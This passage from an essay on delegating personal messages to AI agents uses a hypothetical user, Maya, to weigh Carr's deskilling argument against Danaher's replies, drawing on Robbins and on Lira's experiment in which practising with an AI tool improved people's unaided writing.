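If most people delegate, their messages may also start to sound alike. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, cite studies in which AI improved individuals' work but made it more similar to everyone else's. Their main concern is people who let AI form their judgments, and they concede that there is little evidence yet of how many do. They also worry about a loop in which models influence people and later models learn from those people. This could happen on a small scale on Maya's phone, because her agent learns to imitate her from her old messages, and after a few years it will have written most of them.

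By then Maya may have become worse at writing to her friends. In *The Glass Cage* (2014), Nicholas Carr argued that automation weakens people's minds. Danaher presents this degeneration argument as a reply to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army has to save for decisive moments. By Whitehead's reasoning, an agent that handles Maya's invitations leaves her more attention for things that matter. Carr's reply goes roughly like this:

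1. People understand and remember more when they do the mental work themselves.
2. AI assistants take over that work.
3. So people who rely on assistants lose some of their mental abilities.
4. They may then be unable to think the important thoughts that the assistants were supposed to give them time for.

Carr supports the first step with psychological experiments. In one, people worked on a puzzle in which they had to get missionaries across a river without letting cannibals eat them. People whose software showed them which moves were allowed solved it faster at first, but those without such help later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months afterwards.

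Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they hand over, but he thinks this often doesn't matter. He used to be hopeless at tracking his spending, but his bank's software now does it for him and he saves more money. Carr has a general objection only if he can show that the decline spreads beyond the delegated task or affects an ability too valuable to lose. Carr and others argue that people already live among so many digital distractions that AI could destroy what remains of their capacity for deep thought. Danaher takes this as a reason to use AI carefully rather than give it up. He advises people to avoid AI when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread and the practical benefits are small.

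He also points out that people short of time or money have less attention for anything else, and that an assistant could relieve them. Someone nursing a sick parent might see her friends more often if an agent made the arrangements.

Organising a dinner hardly meets Danaher's conditions for avoiding AI, but comforting a friend might. He thinks Carr's worry is strongest where people sometimes need to be fully present, as in close relationships. In *Beyond convenience*, Robbins (2024) fears that people will lose both practical and moral skills. The practical skill is turning thoughts into organised sentences. The moral skills presumably include noticing what a friend needs and judging what to say, which Maya would need at a hospital bedside, where she can't wait for a draft. Robbins adds that adults may think a skill unimportant because they already have it. A child whose agent writes all her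 thank-you letters may never learn to write them herself.

Experiments on writing give some grounds for optimism. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson in professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practised without it, and some did not practise. When everyone rewrote another letter unaided, those who had practised with AI did best. They scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone, which means a typical member of the AI group outscored about 65% of the group that practised alone. The AI group did better despite spending slightly less time practising and typing only about a quarter as much, and its advantage was just as large a day later. In a separate survey, 65% of people predicted that practising alone would teach more.

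In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten improved as much as those who practised with the tool. They seem to have learned from a good example. If so, Maya may learn from the agent when she reads its drafts, but not when it writes and sends messages by itself. For example, she may notice that the agent asked about Tom's new flat before mentioning dinner, and think to do the same next time.

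Cover letters are a favourable case, however. The lesson covered things like brevity and formatting, which are easy to see in a single example. Participants used the tool once, knew they would have to write without it, and could earn money by doing well. Maya has no test coming and may use her agent every day for years. A good condolence letter could teach her how long such letters are and that it helps to name the person who died, but not what to say about Tom's father. With a finished letter in front of her, she might not stop to think about him.
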